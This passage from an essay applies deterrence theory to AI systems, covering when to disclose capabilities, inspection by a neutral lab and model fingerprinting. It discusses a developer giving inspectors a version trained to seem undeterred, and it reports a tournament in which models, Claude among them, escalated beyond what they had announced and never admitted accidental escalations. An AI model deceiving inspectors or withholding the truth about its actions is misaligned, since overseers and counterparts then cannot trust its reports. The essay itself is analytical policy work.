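As before, an opponent with 30 to gain and 200 to lose is deterred if it believes the chance of retaliation is above 15 per cent. The true chance is 90 per cent, but letting the opponent test a copy of the system would give it a 30 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw. If the opponent currently believes the chance of retaliation is 10 per cent, it will attack without the test, so allowing the test prevents an attack 70 per cent of the time. If it believes the chance is 20 per cent, it is already deterred, and the test only adds a 30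 per cent risk of attack. A system therefore has good reason to prove its strength only when its opponent underestimates it enough to attack.

Disclosure is risky, so even strong systems may stay silent, and opponents cannot assume that silence means weakness, as they could if disclosure were safe. A neutral laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping its copy of the system sealed and reporting only whether the copy passed its test, provided that both sides trusted the laboratory and its security.

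Each side also gains by overstating its resolve, as Fearon argued of states. If an AI system admitted that losing 5 per cent of its capacity would stop it from attacking, others could threaten exactly that much. Its developer might therefore give inspectors a version trained to seem undeterred, much as Mao claimed not to fear nuclear war. A cryptographic fingerprint could show that the tested file matched the one in use, but inspectors would need access to the hardware running it and could then reveal its location to an attacker.

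Payne's tournament gives some reason to doubt that models would volunteer the truth. At nuclear levels, Claude's actions often went further than it had announced. The accident rule escalated a player's move on 46 occasions, and only that player knew the escalation was unintended. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, although an explanation might have calmed the crisis. This behavior may reflect a game that rewarded looking aggressive more than it reflects AI systems in general, and opponents might not have believed a confession.

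Proof of a capacity to retaliate can also alarm an opponent, because a test showing that a copy can cripple a rival's computers after an attack also shows that it could do so before one. An AI developer or its government might therefore have to demonstrate restraint as well as strength. Patell and Guest suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty in the published rules for a model's behaviour, which would give testers something definite to check. They also point out that reassurance need not be complete, since an opponent that doubts it is in danger may need only a little more confidence to hold off. But the developer could rewrite the rules later, and every new version would need new tests. Until those were finished, its rival would be relying on results for a system no longer in use.
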